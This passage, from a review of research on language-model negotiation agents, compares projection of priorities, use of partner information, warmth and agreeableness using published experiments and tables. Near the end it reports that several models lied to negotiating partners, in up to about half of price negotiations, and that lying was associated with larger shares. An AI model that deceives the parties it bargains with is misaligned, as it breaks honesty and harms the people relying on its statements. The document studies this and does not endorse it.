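People make the same mistake. *Egocentrism drives misunderstanding in conflict and negotiation* (2014) describes three experiments in which negotiators based their estimates of the other side's priorities on their own. Bottom and Paese (1997) argue in *False Consensus, Stereotypic Cues, and the Perception of Integrative Potential in Negotiation* that this habit makes negotiators expect a fixed pie. In the supply contract, a buyer that cares most about delivery and assumes the seller does too will expect to compete with the seller over delivery,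 and won't think of offering a shorter warranty in exchange.

The other changes had smaller effects. The reader was right 5.3 points more often when the partner's messages were assertive than when they were accommodating, although the offers were identical. A blunt message may make a priority easier to recognize. Describing the partner as senior or junior made no difference to the share of top priorities the reader got right.

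In the ninth condition, the reader had to say what its partner believed the reader's top priority was. The answer matched the belief reported from the partner's position 72.5 percent of the time, even though such beliefs were correct only 51.2 percent of the time. Li and colleagues infer that agents follow the conversation better than they understand the interests behind it. But a single model answered every probe from both positions, so part of the agreement may come from that model drawing similar conclusions when it reads the same transcript twice.

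### Does projection explain the missed issue?

Li and colleagues use the probes to explain the poor deals. Projection is a plausible reason for missed trades, but it doesn't explain the results on the compatible issue well.

To find a trade, an agent has to know how much its partner cares about each issue, and projection distorts that. To settle a compatible issue, it has to know which outcome the partner wants. A buyer that projected its wishes as well as its priorities would correctly assume that the seller also wanted an early start. The error on a compatible issue is therefore closer to the reverse of projection, since the agent wrongly assumes that its partner wants something different.

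The probe results support this distinction. Giving the reader the partner's priorities instead of the opposite ones improved its guesses about the top priority by 15 points but barely changed how often it recognized the compatible issue (34.1 percent against 35.3). Thompson and Hastie also found that the two errors are unrelated in humans. Li and colleagues suggest making an agent form a hypothesis about its partner before it sees its own table. This might help agents find trades, but there is little reason to expect it to help them notice shared interests.

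Failure to recognize shared interests may not be the whole problem either. The reader identified the compatible issue 36.9 percent of the time from the negotiator's position, but only 23.4 percent of deals settled it at its best level. Some agents may have identified the shared interest and failed to act on it, as people sometimes do. Agents whom Cosentino and colleagues told about the other side's priorities didn't reliably get better deals either. Alternatively, the reader may have identified more than the agents did because it had the finished transcript and was asked directly about compatible issues.

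The link between understanding the partner and making a good deal was weak. Li and colleagues split the 154 deals by how accurately the reader had described the partner. The more accurate half captured the compatible issue 26.7 percent of the time and the less accurate half 18.8 percent, a gap that could easily be chance with so few deals. The more accurate half lost 20.0 percent of the joint value, and the less accurate half lost 21.3 percent. Even a larger gap wouldn't show that better understanding caused better deals, because the researchers measured understanding after the negotiation, and agents speaking plainly during it could improve both.

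### How far the results reach

Li and colleagues don't name the two model families or the model that answered the probes. This is a serious gap because models available in 2026 differ widely in ability, and a reader can't tell whether the agents that missed three quarters of the shared interests were among the best available or small, cheap models that few companies would trust to negotiate a contract.

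The projection effect appeared for both model families and in both roles, ranging from 13.8 to 17.5 points, so it doesn't depend on which agent wrote the transcript. But a single model read all the transcripts, and the effect could be a bias of that model. The deals don't depend on its readings, so the 76.6 percent figure is more reliable than any of the claims about what the agents believed.

The scenarios are also artificial and similar to one another, each with exactly one compatible issue. In a real negotiation, one side may know from experience that the other also wants an early start, or a manager may mention it before the talks begin. But a real contract may have dozens of terms, which could make a shared interest easier to overlook.

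No one appears to have published a replication as of early December 2026. Li and colleagues propose having a second model answer the probes. They also propose telling agents varying amounts about their partners before they negotiate, to test whether better understanding causes better deals. Repeating the compatible-issue test with named models would be simpler than either, because it requires only the final contracts and the two tables of points.

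## Knowing the other side's priorities and trading on them

To test whether understanding the other side leads to a better deal, Cosentino and colleagues told some agents in their simulated car sale what the other side wanted before they started. When both sides knew each other's priorities, the deals they reached were about a third closer to the Pareto frontier. But a seller that knew the buyer's priorities did no better for itself than one that didn't.

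An agent can be good at forming a partner model (an estimate of the other side's priorities and reservation value) but poor at using it to ask for something in return when making offers.

### Early tests of partner models

Kwon, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?*, tested these abilities separately, using records of negotiations between people. In one set, two campers divide food, water and firewood, and a model reads the conversation from one camper's point of view and identifies what the other values most. GPT-4 was the most accurate at this, while most of the smaller open-weight models did about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. On the harder of two sets of questions about players' highest and lowest priorities, GPT-4 was right 82.5 percent of the time, GPT-3.5 63.8 percent, and the open-weight models 31 to 54 percent. As the models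 were given more of the conversation, they became more accurate about the partner's priorities but less accurate about their own, which the prompt stated outright.

Kwon and colleagues also had the models write the next message, and five expert judges rated 50 of the replies from 1 to 5. GPT-4's messages were about as coherent as people's. In the game with books, hats and balls, the judges rated them significantly less strategic, at 4.04 against 4.39. In the camping game, the gap was too small to be clear. The other general-purpose models scored significantly below people on strategy in both games. In one conversation, a camper said they were good at making fires and could give up all the wood, but the models didn't use this in their counteroffers. The models also tended to go along with unfair offers.

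These were single replies to conversations that people had already finished, so the ratings don't show what the models would have earned in a negotiation of their own.

### Telling agents what the other side wants

The car sale has ten terms. Four are numbers (price, delivery time, down payment and trade-in allowance), five are choices from a list (model, color, interior, warranty and service plan), and the last is whether accessories are included. A program randomly draws new private weights for each negotiation. The buyer always wants a lower price and the seller a higher one, but each side has its own favorite option on the five list terms, and these favorites sometimes match.

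An informed agent sees the other side's preferences sorted into critical, important and flexible. It learns which outcome the other side prefers on each term but not the exact weights. Cosentino and colleagues ran 100 negotiations in each of four conditions, with neither side informed, only the buyer informed, only the seller informed, or both informed. They used Qwen3-235B and then repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, another open-weight model from 2025. Both models write out their reasoning before each offer, so the researchers could compare what an agent seemed to believe with what it proposed.

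Along with the list, the informed agent received instructions to demand something in return for conceding the other side's critical items and never to give anything away for free. The experiment therefore tests the information together with instructions for exploiting it. Every agent, informed or not, also had instructions to trade unimportant terms for important ones and a reminder that reaching a deal matters.

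The table gives the results for Qwen3-235B, with payoffs again scaled from 0 (walking away) to 1 (the ideal contract).

| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | Total | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Informing both sides raised the total by about 5 percent. When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance, but the seller's loss is less than twice its standard error. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.070 and the seller lost only 0.016. It is safer to conclude that the information didn't help the seller than that it hurt.

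These averages appear to cover only agreed deals. If failed negotiations count as zero, the total for Qwen3-235B falls from 0.95 to 0.87 when only the seller is informed and rises to 0.99 when both sides are. The drop comes from the 22 percent failure rate, which may be due to chance, since DeepSeek-R1 failed about equally often in the same two conditions (10 and 11 percent).

Buyers did better than sellers even when neither side was informed. When the two wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service plan, the buyer got its choice between 63 and 91 percent of the time, depending on the term. Sellers could have charged more for giving way, but when they gave way on the model or interior, the final price was within 1,000 dollars of the price when the buyer gave way.

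### What agents got for their concessions

Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read each agent's reasoning and list what the agent thought its partner wanted. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the partner's five highest priorities and which way the partner wanted it to go. By the middle of the negotiation, informed agents were right roughly 70 percent of the time or more, and uninformed agents also did better than chance. In one negotiation, an informed buyer noted before any offers that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual service, but cared little about the trade-in or down payment, so the buyer could push on those.

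The informed agents' accuracy mostly shows that they read and remembered the list. Inferring priorities from a conversation is harder, and agents that have to do this may also assume their partner shares their own priorities.

The researchers then compared each offer with the same agent's previous one, using two quantities. Let Δ be the change in the offer on one issue, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let *p* be +1 if the agent believes its partner wants a higher value on that issue and −1 if it believes the partner wants a lower one. Let *o* be +1 or −1 in the same way for what the agent itself wants. Then:

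Concession toward the partner = sum of max(0, *p* × Δ)

Gain on own priorities = (1/*K*) × sum of (*o* × Δ)

The first sum covers the issues on which the agent mentions the partner's wishes in its reasoning. The second covers the *K* issues with the most weight for the agent.

Suppose the seller in the supply contract knows that the buyer wants fast delivery and a long warranty. In one offer, the seller moves delivery 0.2 toward the buyer's ideal and the warranty 0.2 toward its own. Its concession is 0.2, all from delivery, because the warranty moved against the buyer and counts as zero. If *K* is 1, only the warranty counts as a priority for the seller, so its own gain is also 0.2 and the offer is a trade. If the seller had moved only delivery, its concession would still be 0.2 but its own gain would be 0.

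When Qwen3-235B made a concession, its own average gain on that turn was close to zero or negative. When only one side knew the other's priorities, that side usually got the least for its concessions. On issues sellers thought the buyer cared about, their offers tended to fall on the buyer's side of the midpoint, while buyers' offers tended to fall on their own side. DeepSeek-R1 sellers behaved similarly, but its buyers were more accommodating than Qwen's.

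However, the own-gain measure can miss a good trade. If *K* is 2 in the example, delivery also counts as one of the seller's priorities. The 0.2 the seller gave up on delivery cancels the 0.2 it won on warranty, so its own gain is 0, even though the offer is worth 6 points more to each side than the previous one. This happens because the measure gives both issues the same weight, while the seller cares twice as much about warranty.

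The score also covers only one agent's offers at a time. If the seller gives way on delivery and the buyer then gives way on warranty, they have made a trade, but each step looks like a concession for nothing. Agents that open near their ideal contracts also have to give something up to reach a deal, so some negative scores are expected. The car prices come from the final contracts, so they are better evidence that sellers gave things away.

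### The pull of the opening price

Across 123 negotiations over a sedan, the final price closely followed the first price either side named. It was only weakly related to how much the buyer or seller cared about price.

If the agents had been trading well, the weights should have mattered more. When payoffs add up across issues, an efficient contract usually settles an issue entirely in one side's favor, as the best supply contract does with delivery and warranty. A buyer that cares a lot about price should therefore tend to get a low price and concede on other issues. Cosentino and colleagues conclude that their agents adjusted from the first number in the conversation instead of looking for trades.

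The researchers didn't assign opening prices at random, so the correlation doesn't prove that the opening price determined the final one. The prompt may also be partly responsible. The sample prompts sort an agent's own preferences into the same three groups (critical, important and flexible) without giving point values. An agent can still tell from this that price matters more than color, but it can't calculate how many dollars a better warranty is worth. In most of the other experiments, agents had a table of points and could make that calculation.

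### Requiring a trade in every offer

If agents know what the other side wants but don't ask for anything in return, making them ask might help. A second experiment tested this by adding a template to the prompt. Before each offer, the agent had to name a term to concede and explain why giving it up would lose it little, name a term to demand, and combine the two in a sentence of the form "I'll give them this if they give me that." If no trade made sense, the agent could say why and move on. Both sides used the template, and each condition had 100 negotiations.

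| Condition | Distance to frontier, Qwen3-235B | No deal | Distance to frontier, DeepSeek-R1 | No deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither informed, no template | 0.084 | 5% | 0.109 | 8% |
| Neither informed, template | 0.095 | 5% | 0.120 | 7% |
| Both informed, no template | 0.053 | 13% | 0.074 | 11% |
| Both informed, template | 0.058 | 20% | 0.066 | 13% |

The template did not clearly change efficiency for either model. Among informed Qwen agents, the average distance to the frontier rose from 0.053 to 0.058, well within the margin of error. The share of their negotiations that ended without agreement rose from 13 to 20 percent, which could also be chance with samples this small.

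Two sensible trades can conflict when each side asks for a concession on the same issue. In one exchange, the buyer offered to settle the down payment at 15 percent in return for a 7,000-dollar trade-in allowance. The seller replied that it could include the accessories, but only if the trade-in allowance went back to 5,000 dollars. Both sides had offered something, but they were back to haggling over the trade-in allowance.

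The test is weaker evidence about agents that have never thought of trading. The agents tested had already been told to trade, and the informed ones had been warned against free concessions, so the template added a format to advice they already had. The template also covers one exchange at a time and doesn't have the agent compare complete packages, as a negotiator would to find the best combination of ten terms.

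### Did the information go unused?

Cosentino and colleagues conclude that agents can model the other side's preferences but don't reliably use that knowledge to bargain strategically. Their efficiency results complicate this conclusion. Without the template, informing both sides cut the distance to the frontier by 37 percent with Qwen3-235B (from 0.084 to 0.053) and by 32 percent with DeepSeek-R1 (from 0.109 to 0.074). Each reduction is about three times its standard error or more. The information, or the advice that came with it, improved the contracts.

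Some of that improvement might come from difficult negotiations dropping out of the average, since Qwen's failure rate rose from 5 to 13 percent. But in the first experiment, negotiations under the same two conditions failed 13 and 14 percent of the time, so knowing the other side's priorities doesn't seem to have a consistent effect on failures. DeepSeek-R1's failure rate rose by only three points, while its distance from the Pareto frontier fell by a third.

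The conclusion is compatible with the efficiency results because it concerns claiming value, not how close deals come to the frontier. The researchers' standard for strategic use is an agent that pushes its partner down to the reservation value and keeps the rest. A deal can move toward the frontier without either side doing this, and even without a trade. Suppose the seller starts from the midpoint supply contract and gives the buyer everything it wants on delivery, getting nothing back. The payoffs go from (50, 50) to (80, 35). The joint gain rises from 40 to 55 and the distance to the frontier falls from 26.8 to 6.7, although the seller is 15 points worse off.

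The results for Qwen3-235B look somewhat like this. When both sides were informed in the first experiment, the buyer gained 0.080 and the seller lost 0.028. With DeepSeek-R1, the buyer gained 0.041 and the seller 0.029, as one would expect if they had traded. Neither increase is clearly above zero, but both sides' payoffs rose by similar amounts in the second experiment too.

The list could also help when both sides want the same thing. If both prefer the sedan, an informed agent can stop bargaining over the car. The published averages don't separate shared preferences, one-sided concessions and real trades, so it's unclear which of these brought the deals closer to the frontier. They do show that knowing the other side's priorities leads to more efficient contracts, even if the informed agent doesn't profit.

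### Acting on a known bottom line

Bargaining over a single price is a simpler test of whether agents can use what they know, because there are no trades to find. *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TERMS-Bench, in which 13 models bargain with a simulated partner. The partner follows fixed rules that depend on three hidden facts: its reservation value, its urgency to reach a deal, and its stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive).

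The researchers first let a model negotiate normally. Then, in every round, they give it the best possible estimate of the hidden facts based on the negotiation so far, calculated with Bayes' rule. In a third condition, they tell the model the facts themselves. Finally, they compute the payoff of a reference program that knows the simulator's rules and uses them to plan its offers. The table shows how much of the gap between the normal model and the reference program each step closes, with the remainder in the last column.

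| Model | Given the best estimate | Then told the facts | Remaining gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

A negative remaining gap means the model beat the reference program, which considers only a coarse grid of possible values. Each percentage is a share of that model's own gap, and GPT-4o mini's gap was much larger than the others'.

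GPT-4o mini fits the description of an agent that can't use the information it has, since even the true facts barely helped it. Claude Opus 4.7 doesn't fit, because it gained a great deal from the true facts, though almost nothing from a good estimate. It may be unable to bargain well when the other side's limit could lie anywhere in a range. Alternatively, its own estimate may already have been good enough, or the calculated one may have been too vague to change its offers.

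Other results from the benchmark also show that better information about a partner does not always lead to higher earnings. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs about its partner but captured 60 percent of the available gain, against 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. All 13 models earned less when the partner's wording gave real clues to its stance than when the wording was neutral, and for nine of them the difference was larger than chance would easily explain.

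In price bargaining, though, the other side's reservation value is almost all an agent needs to know, because it can make an offer just inside that value. With a list of the other side's priorities over ten terms, the agent can see which way to trade but still has to work out the package. Zhang and colleagues leave negotiations over several issues to future work.

### Newer models and exact values

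By November 2026, some models were using information about the other side to benefit themselves at the expense of the joint gain. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten models trade goods with copies of themselves. The main version has two goods, and each agent holds mostly the one the other prefers. Depending on the condition, the agents know nothing about each other's values, know which good the other prefers, or know the exact values. They have eight messages to agree on a swap, and each model plays 90 markets in each condition.

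Suppose agent A has three units of X and one of Y, while agent B has one of X and three of Y. A unit of X is worth 5 to A and 55 to B, and a unit of Y is worth 95 to A and 45 to B. If they swap all three of A's units of X for all three of B's units of Y, A gains 270 and B gains 30, for a joint gain of 300. But B can demand all three units of X for a single unit of Y. A still gains 80, so it has reason to accept, and B gains 120, but the joint gain falls to 200. B can find the full swap knowing only that A prefers Y, but knowing A's exact values would also let it work out how much Y it can hold back.

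The table gives the average share of joint gain for four of the models, counting failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Knows which good the other prefers | Knows exact values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Sol | 97.7% | 90.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 97.2% | 88.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1% | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 68.9% | 79.0% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 also did worse with exact values, while Grok 4.3 did better. In several cases, the models that lost efficiency were already finding nearly all the joint gain, so more detail could do little except help them claim more of it. Erdogan and colleagues count how often an agent makes a counteroffer that is better for itself but worse for the two sides together. In the 30 markets where B had more to gain from such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol made them 0.63 times per negotiation when it knew only the preferred good and 1.50 times when it knew the exact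 values. B's payoff rose by 11.1 percent of the largest possible joint gain, and A's fell by 22.5 percent. The informed Qwen sellers in the car sale got no such advantage.

These demands don't always lower the joint gain. GPT-6 Luna also made more of them when it had exact values, but it still reached better deals overall. For four of the models, the researchers also had a third copy propose a swap to maximize the joint gain, which each side could accept or reject. With exact values, its proposals led to nearly the largest possible gain. When those four models negotiated directly over the same goods, they did better knowing only which good the other side preferred than knowing the exact values. The exact values were enough to find an efficient swap, but self-interested agents also used them to demand a better one for themselves.

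Finding the swap is harder with more goods, and exact values become more useful. With ten goods, exact values raised the share of joint gain for nine of the ten models, including GPT-5.1, which rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent. GPT-6 Sol's share barely changed. The size of the benefit is uncertain because this part of the study used only 12 markets, built from six underlying ones.

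## Agreeableness and joint-gain search compared

*Agreeableness* is a general readiness to be pleasant, concede and close a deal. *Joint-gain search* means using information about both sides' priorities to look for deals that are better for both. Either can produce a polite conversation and a signed contract, sometimes the same contract. A negotiator that concedes easily can bring a contract closer to the Pareto frontier without looking for a better one, but if it only concedes, the quality of the deal depends on what its partner asks for.

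### How giving way can look efficient

Suppose the buyer in the supply contract will accept any deal worth at least its reservation value of 30 points. The first four rows below show that the result depends on which terms the buyer gives up. In the last two rows, both sides concede.

| How the parties concede | Buyer | Seller | Joint gain | Distance to frontier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both split every issue | 50 | 50 | 40 | 26.8 |
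| Buyer yields to 30, seller chooses the terms | 30 | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Buyer yields equally on delivery and warranty, middle date | 30 | 70 | 40 | 17.9 |
| Buyer yields all of delivery and a third of warranty, earliest date | 30 | 60 | 30 | 26.8 |
| Each gives up the issue it values most, earliest date | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40.2 |
| Each gives up the issue the other values most, earliest date | 70 | 70 | 80 | 0 |

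The contract at (30, 90) has a joint payoff of 120, compared with 100 for the midpoint split. The seller's self-interested search was enough to find it without any help from the buyer. The buyer's readiness to yield affected only how the joint payoff was divided.

In the third row, the parties don't trade one issue for another. The buyer gives up the same fraction of delivery as of warranty, and the date stays in the middle, so the joint gain is the same as at the midpoint, but the contract is a third closer to the frontier. A contract that gives the seller everything it wants is always on the frontier, because any change would hurt the seller, so even indiscriminate concessions to one side tend to shorten the distance. If a study reports only that distance, a negotiator that simply gives in can therefore appear skilled.

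In the fifth row, both sides are generous and both end up worse off, as in O. Henry's story "The Gift of the Magi", where a wife sells her hair to buy a chain for her husband's watch while he sells the watch to buy combs for her hair. The last row takes just as much willingness to concede, but there the agents know which concession is worth more to the partner than to themselves.

If language models project their own priorities onto the partner, as the model that read transcripts for Li and colleagues did, they may concede on the wrong issues. For example, an agreeable buyer that cared most about delivery would concede on delivery, assuming the seller also valued it most.

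### Is informed accommodation a kind of search?

*Accommodation* means moving an offer toward what the other side wants without getting anything in return. A negotiator can do this knowing the other side's priorities. If the buyer knows that the seller cares most about the warranty, and the seller knows that the buyer cares most about delivery, each can give the other its favorite issue, and they reach (70, 70) without haggling. They seem to have found the joint gain even though neither demanded anything.

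But the method works here only because each side's favorite issue matters less to the other. If the buyer's table instead gave 80 points to warranty, 10 to delivery and 10 to the date, while the seller's stayed the same, both sides would care most about the warranty. All four contracts below have the earliest date.

| Contract | Buyer | Seller | Joint payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Middle on delivery and warranty | 55 | 55 | 110 |
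| Warranty to seller, delivery to buyer | 20 | 70 | 90 |
| Warranty to buyer, delivery to seller | 90 | 40 | 130 |
| Warranty 65 percent toward buyer, delivery to seller | 62 | 61 | 123 |

A buyer that concedes the seller's top priority and gets its own way on delivery earns 20 points, 10 fewer than it would get by walking away. The joint payoff is also lower than if the two had split both issues. If the seller accommodates the buyer instead, the joint payoff rises to 130. In both cases, each agent knows its partner's top priority but can't tell from that which of them should give way.

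To work that out, an agent has to compare the two tables. The warranty is worth a third more to the buyer than to the seller, while delivery is worth three times as much to the seller as to the buyer. The parties should therefore give the seller better delivery terms and compensate the buyer with better warranty terms, as in the last contract in the table. Both parties prefer that contract to meeting in the middle.

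The objection is partly right. An agent that concedes an issue because it loses less than its partner gains is using both sides' priorities, and that is joint-gain search even if its motive is kindness. An agent that concedes because its partner wants something is only accommodating, though with some payoffs it may reach the same contract. The difference is whether the agent's offers depend on both sides' payoff tables or only one, regardless of its tone or motive.

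### Evidence that would tell them apart

Changing the payoffs is the most direct way to find out what the offers depend on. Suppose researchers run the original supply contract, then run it again with the weights on delivery and warranty swapped for both sides. The joint payoffs in the two versions are:

Original = 90 + 30*d* − 30*w* + 20*s*

Swapped = 90 − 30*d* + 30*w* + 20*s*

If the agents settle on the same terms in both versions, the delivery and warranty parts cancel and the average is 90 + 20*s*. That can't exceed 110, or 62.5 percent of the largest joint gain. The limit applies whether the agents split every issue, always let the seller win, or always trade delivery for warranty. Agents that always make that trade earn 140 in the original version, where it looks like expert logrolling, and 80 in the swapped one. An average reliably above 110 would mean that the agreed terms depend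 on the payoffs.

Agents could pass this test through informed accommodation, because their favorite issues swap along with everything else. That would be harder if only the buyer's table changed, as in the 80-point example.

*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) compares people with four language models in six scenarios that vary which side has more bargaining power. People adapted their offers, while the models tended to start near one end of the range of possible agreements and aim for a fixed point regardless of their bargaining power. This suggests that some models from that year did not adapt to their circumstances as they should have. But bargaining power affects how much a party can claim, and an agent could ignore it and still respond well to a change in how much each side values each issue.

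Refusals also help distinguish joint-gain search from agreeableness. An agreeable agent may sign a contract worth less than its reservation value, while an agent that understands its own payoffs will refuse it. When rounds remain, an agent searching for joint gains should also answer an acceptable but inefficient offer with one that is better for both sides. In the supply contract, it might answer (50, 50) with (65, 65), whereas an agreeable agent would accept (50, 50).

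The settlements on each issue help distinguish a full trade from a one-sided one. At (30, 90), the seller gets everything it wanted on the warranty, but delivery is only a third of the way toward the buyer's ideal. The offers leading up to a contract show whether a concession led the partner to concede something in return, if researchers also count what the partner gives up in its next offer.

Counting questions can be a misleading way to measure joint-gain search because some questions, such as whether a price sounds reasonable, are merely polite. Asking whether delivery or warranty matters more produces information that can change the next offer, and the useful evidence is whether that offer does change. The agreement rate is the least informative measure, since Li and colleagues' agents agreed 96 percent of the time and still lost a fifth of the joint value.

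### Warm and dominant agents in a competition

The largest experiment on friendly and forceful agents is a competition that Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues at MIT held in February 2025. Participants from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. In the final round, 197 agents each bargained with every other agent, in both roles, over the price of a chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. All of them ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, which was told to act as if it knew nothing about negotiation and to follow only the participant's advice.

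The organizers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs). It rated dominance (forcefulness in pressing one's own interests) separately, so a prompt could score high on both. One organizer rated a fifth of the prompts by hand and largely agreed with the model's ratings.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that warm agents consistently did better than cold ones, but in the two contracts with several issues, their advantage came from closing more deals. The table shows the predicted difference in points between a prompt rated 100 and a prompt rated 0 on each trait, with the other held constant. An asterisk marks differences that could easily be zero.

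| Outcome | Warmth, employment | Warmth, rental | Dominance, employment | Dominance, rental |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both sides' total, all negotiations | +676 | +1,043 | −52* | −191* |
| Both sides' total, agreed deals | +6* | −14* | −13 | −34 |
| Agent's own points, all negotiations | +223 | +452 | +52* | −33* |
| Agent's own points, agreed deals | −66 | −179 | +56 | +20* |

Warm agents did not create more value per deal. An agreed employment contract was worth about 4,300 points to the two sides together, and an agreed rental contract about 5,500, so a difference of 6 or 14 points is negligible.

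They did reach many more deals. Each side got 500 points when talks failed, so reaching an agreement added roughly 3,300 points to the combined score in one exercise and 4,500 in the other. If the warmest prompts raised the agreement rate by 20 to 23 percentage points, that alone would produce the gains in the first row. An increase that large was possible because, on average, 31 percent of the employment negotiations and 37 percent of the rental ones ended without a deal.

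When they reached a deal, warm agents earned less and their partners earned more. In the rental exercise, agents with the warmest prompts earned 179 fewer points per deal than those with the coldest, and their partners earned 168 more than the coldest agents' partners. In the employment exercise, the warmest agents earned 66 fewer and their partners 82 more. The combined score hardly changed, so warmth shifted points from one side to the other. Warm agents still earned more across all their negotiations because they reached deals more often, and a slightly worse deal was worth much more than no deal.

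Within agreed deals, dominance had the opposite but weaker pattern. Dominant agents claimed more in employment contracts and about $8 more in sales of the chair. In the multi-issue contracts, their deals were worth very slightly less to the two sides combined. Averaged over all negotiations, dominance made no clear difference to the points an agent earned in either contract.

There are two reasons for caution about the per-deal comparison. Warm agents may have closed difficult negotiations that cold agents would have lost, and those could have ended in poorer contracts, which would hide some of the benefit of warmth. The agreed contracts were also very similar, with totals in the employment exercise typically differing from the predicted value by only 87 points, or 2 percent. Either nearly every pair found the best contract or nearly every pair settled on a similar compromise, and both would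 leave little room for the prompts to affect the totals.

The results also show that counting questions isn't enough to measure joint-gain search. The warmest prompts led agents to ask about 0.4 more questions per message than the coldest ones, but the extra questions didn't lead to more valuable deals. In the printed conversations, many of these questions were only about what the partner thought of the latest price.

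MIT Sloan contrasts two of the agents. "The Art of the Deal", which was prompted to win by ruthless tactics, often drove its partners to walk away and so struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport, find out what its partner wanted and why, and then use that information to get as much as it could. GPT-4.5 rated that prompt 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. Joint-gain search also involves learning what the partner wants and using it in later offers, but for both sides' benefit. In one sale, the buyer's agent called it a great compromise to pay Therapist 2.0 $126 for a used chair and a small cushion, though the buyer could have bought a similar chair at a store for $120.

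In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh says that warmth alone was not enough and that agents also had to stand up for their own interests. Curhan adds in the same article that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other treats it. This fits the regression results. If warmth works by keeping partners from leaving, it should help least with partners whose alternatives are poor.

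### Agents told to be agreeable

An earlier experiment tested agreeableness alongside the other Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism). In *LLMs with Personalities in Multi-issue Negotiation Games*, Noh and Chang (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo agents short character descriptions, each high or low in one trait. Every type negotiated with every type, including its own, over how to divide 100 dollars and over ten apples, ten bananas and ten crepes. Each pair had six rounds to agree, and both agents got nothing if they failed.

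In the second game, one agent valued an apple at 1 dollar, a banana at 2 and a crepe at 3, and the other valued an apple at 3, a banana at 2 and a crepe at 1. An even split of everything is worth 30 dollars to each agent. If the first agent takes all the crepes, the second takes all the apples, and they share the bananas equally, each gets 40. As in the two-good experiment by Albayaydh and Zhao, splitting everything evenly captures 75 percent of the best total.

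The agents reached agreement in 64.3 percent of the 1,000 games over money and 89.0 percent of the 500 games over food. Across both kinds of game, the personalities with the highest average payoffs were those that reached agreement most often, and they tended to be accommodating. When Noh and Chang excluded games that ended without agreement, disagreeable agents did best over money. Against highly agreeable partners, they took an average of 67 of the 100 dollars when they made the opening offer and 59 when they didn't. The highly agreeable agents did not come out ahead of any other type.

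When agents had food to trade, the disagreeable ones lost most of that advantage. When the two sides reached a deal, agents with high and low agreeableness earned similar amounts on average. Noh and Chang report that the best deals for highly agreeable agents came close to the Pareto frontier, and suggest that cooperative agents were better at using differences in what the two sides valued.

The evidence for that suggestion is weak because it comes from games between highly agreeable and highly disagreeable agents, and the design allowed only ten such games over food. Efficiency is also a property of the whole deal, so a deal's position relative to the frontier can't show which agent found it. The agreeable agent may have proposed a good trade or accepted one its partner wanted. And since the deals near the frontier were the agreeable agent's *best* ones, they provide little evidence about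 its typical deal.

The experiment also shows that refusing offers isn't always a sign of good judgment. Of 130 food games that reached the sixth round, 64 ended with an agent turning down the last offer and getting nothing. Walking away was worth zero, so any offer with even one apple would have been better. A study that uses refusals to detect a search for joint gains has to check each one against the agent's reservation value.

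### Reputation, lying and the size of a share

Good behavior also seems to put newer models at a disadvantage when they bargain over several issues. Zhu and colleagues had language models judge from the transcripts whether each side had lied and how good a reputation it deserved, without telling them which model they were judging. They then related these judgments to how the two sides divided the joint gain in 3,270 multi-issue deals between different models.

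Compared with equal honesty, always lying to a partner that never lies was associated with a share of the gain 3.2 percentage points larger. A one-point advantage in reputation was associated with a share 22.8 points smaller, but the models' average reputations ranged only from about 0.56 to 0.64. For typical differences in lying and reputation, the two associations are nearly equal in size, at 1.9 points more for lying and 1.8 points less for a better reputation.

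These are associations, and the direction of causation is unclear. The judge may rate an agent as less trustworthy because it presses hard for a bigger share. GPT-5 is a counterexample at the level of whole models, since it had one of the two best reputations and also took the largest average share across the two multi-issue cases and a price negotiation.

The regression also covers only the division of the joint gain, not its size. Zhu and colleagues' job-offer results allow a rough comparison, which suggests that being a pleasant partner and finding good trades are different abilities. The judges rated Claude Opus 4.5 almost as highly as Gemini 3 Pro (0.632 against 0.637), but when each model negotiated with a copy of itself, Claude Opus 4.5 captured 80 percent of the joint gain and Gemini 3 Pro captured 95 percent. Grok 3 Mini had the lowest reputation but captured 90 percent in the deals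 it closed.

Lying was often less common when models negotiated several issues rather than only a price. OpenAI's o4-mini lied in 6.4 percent of multi-issue negotiations and 46.8 percent of price negotiations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lied in 23.3 and 50.4 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that with only a price to discuss, most arguments rely on claims about costs and rival quotes that nobody can check. An honest partner gives a negotiator a chance to find joint gains but doesn't guarantee that it will. o4-mini was one of the most truthful models in the multi-issue cases, but its deals with itself on the job offer were among the least efficient.

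### What happens when people avoid conflict

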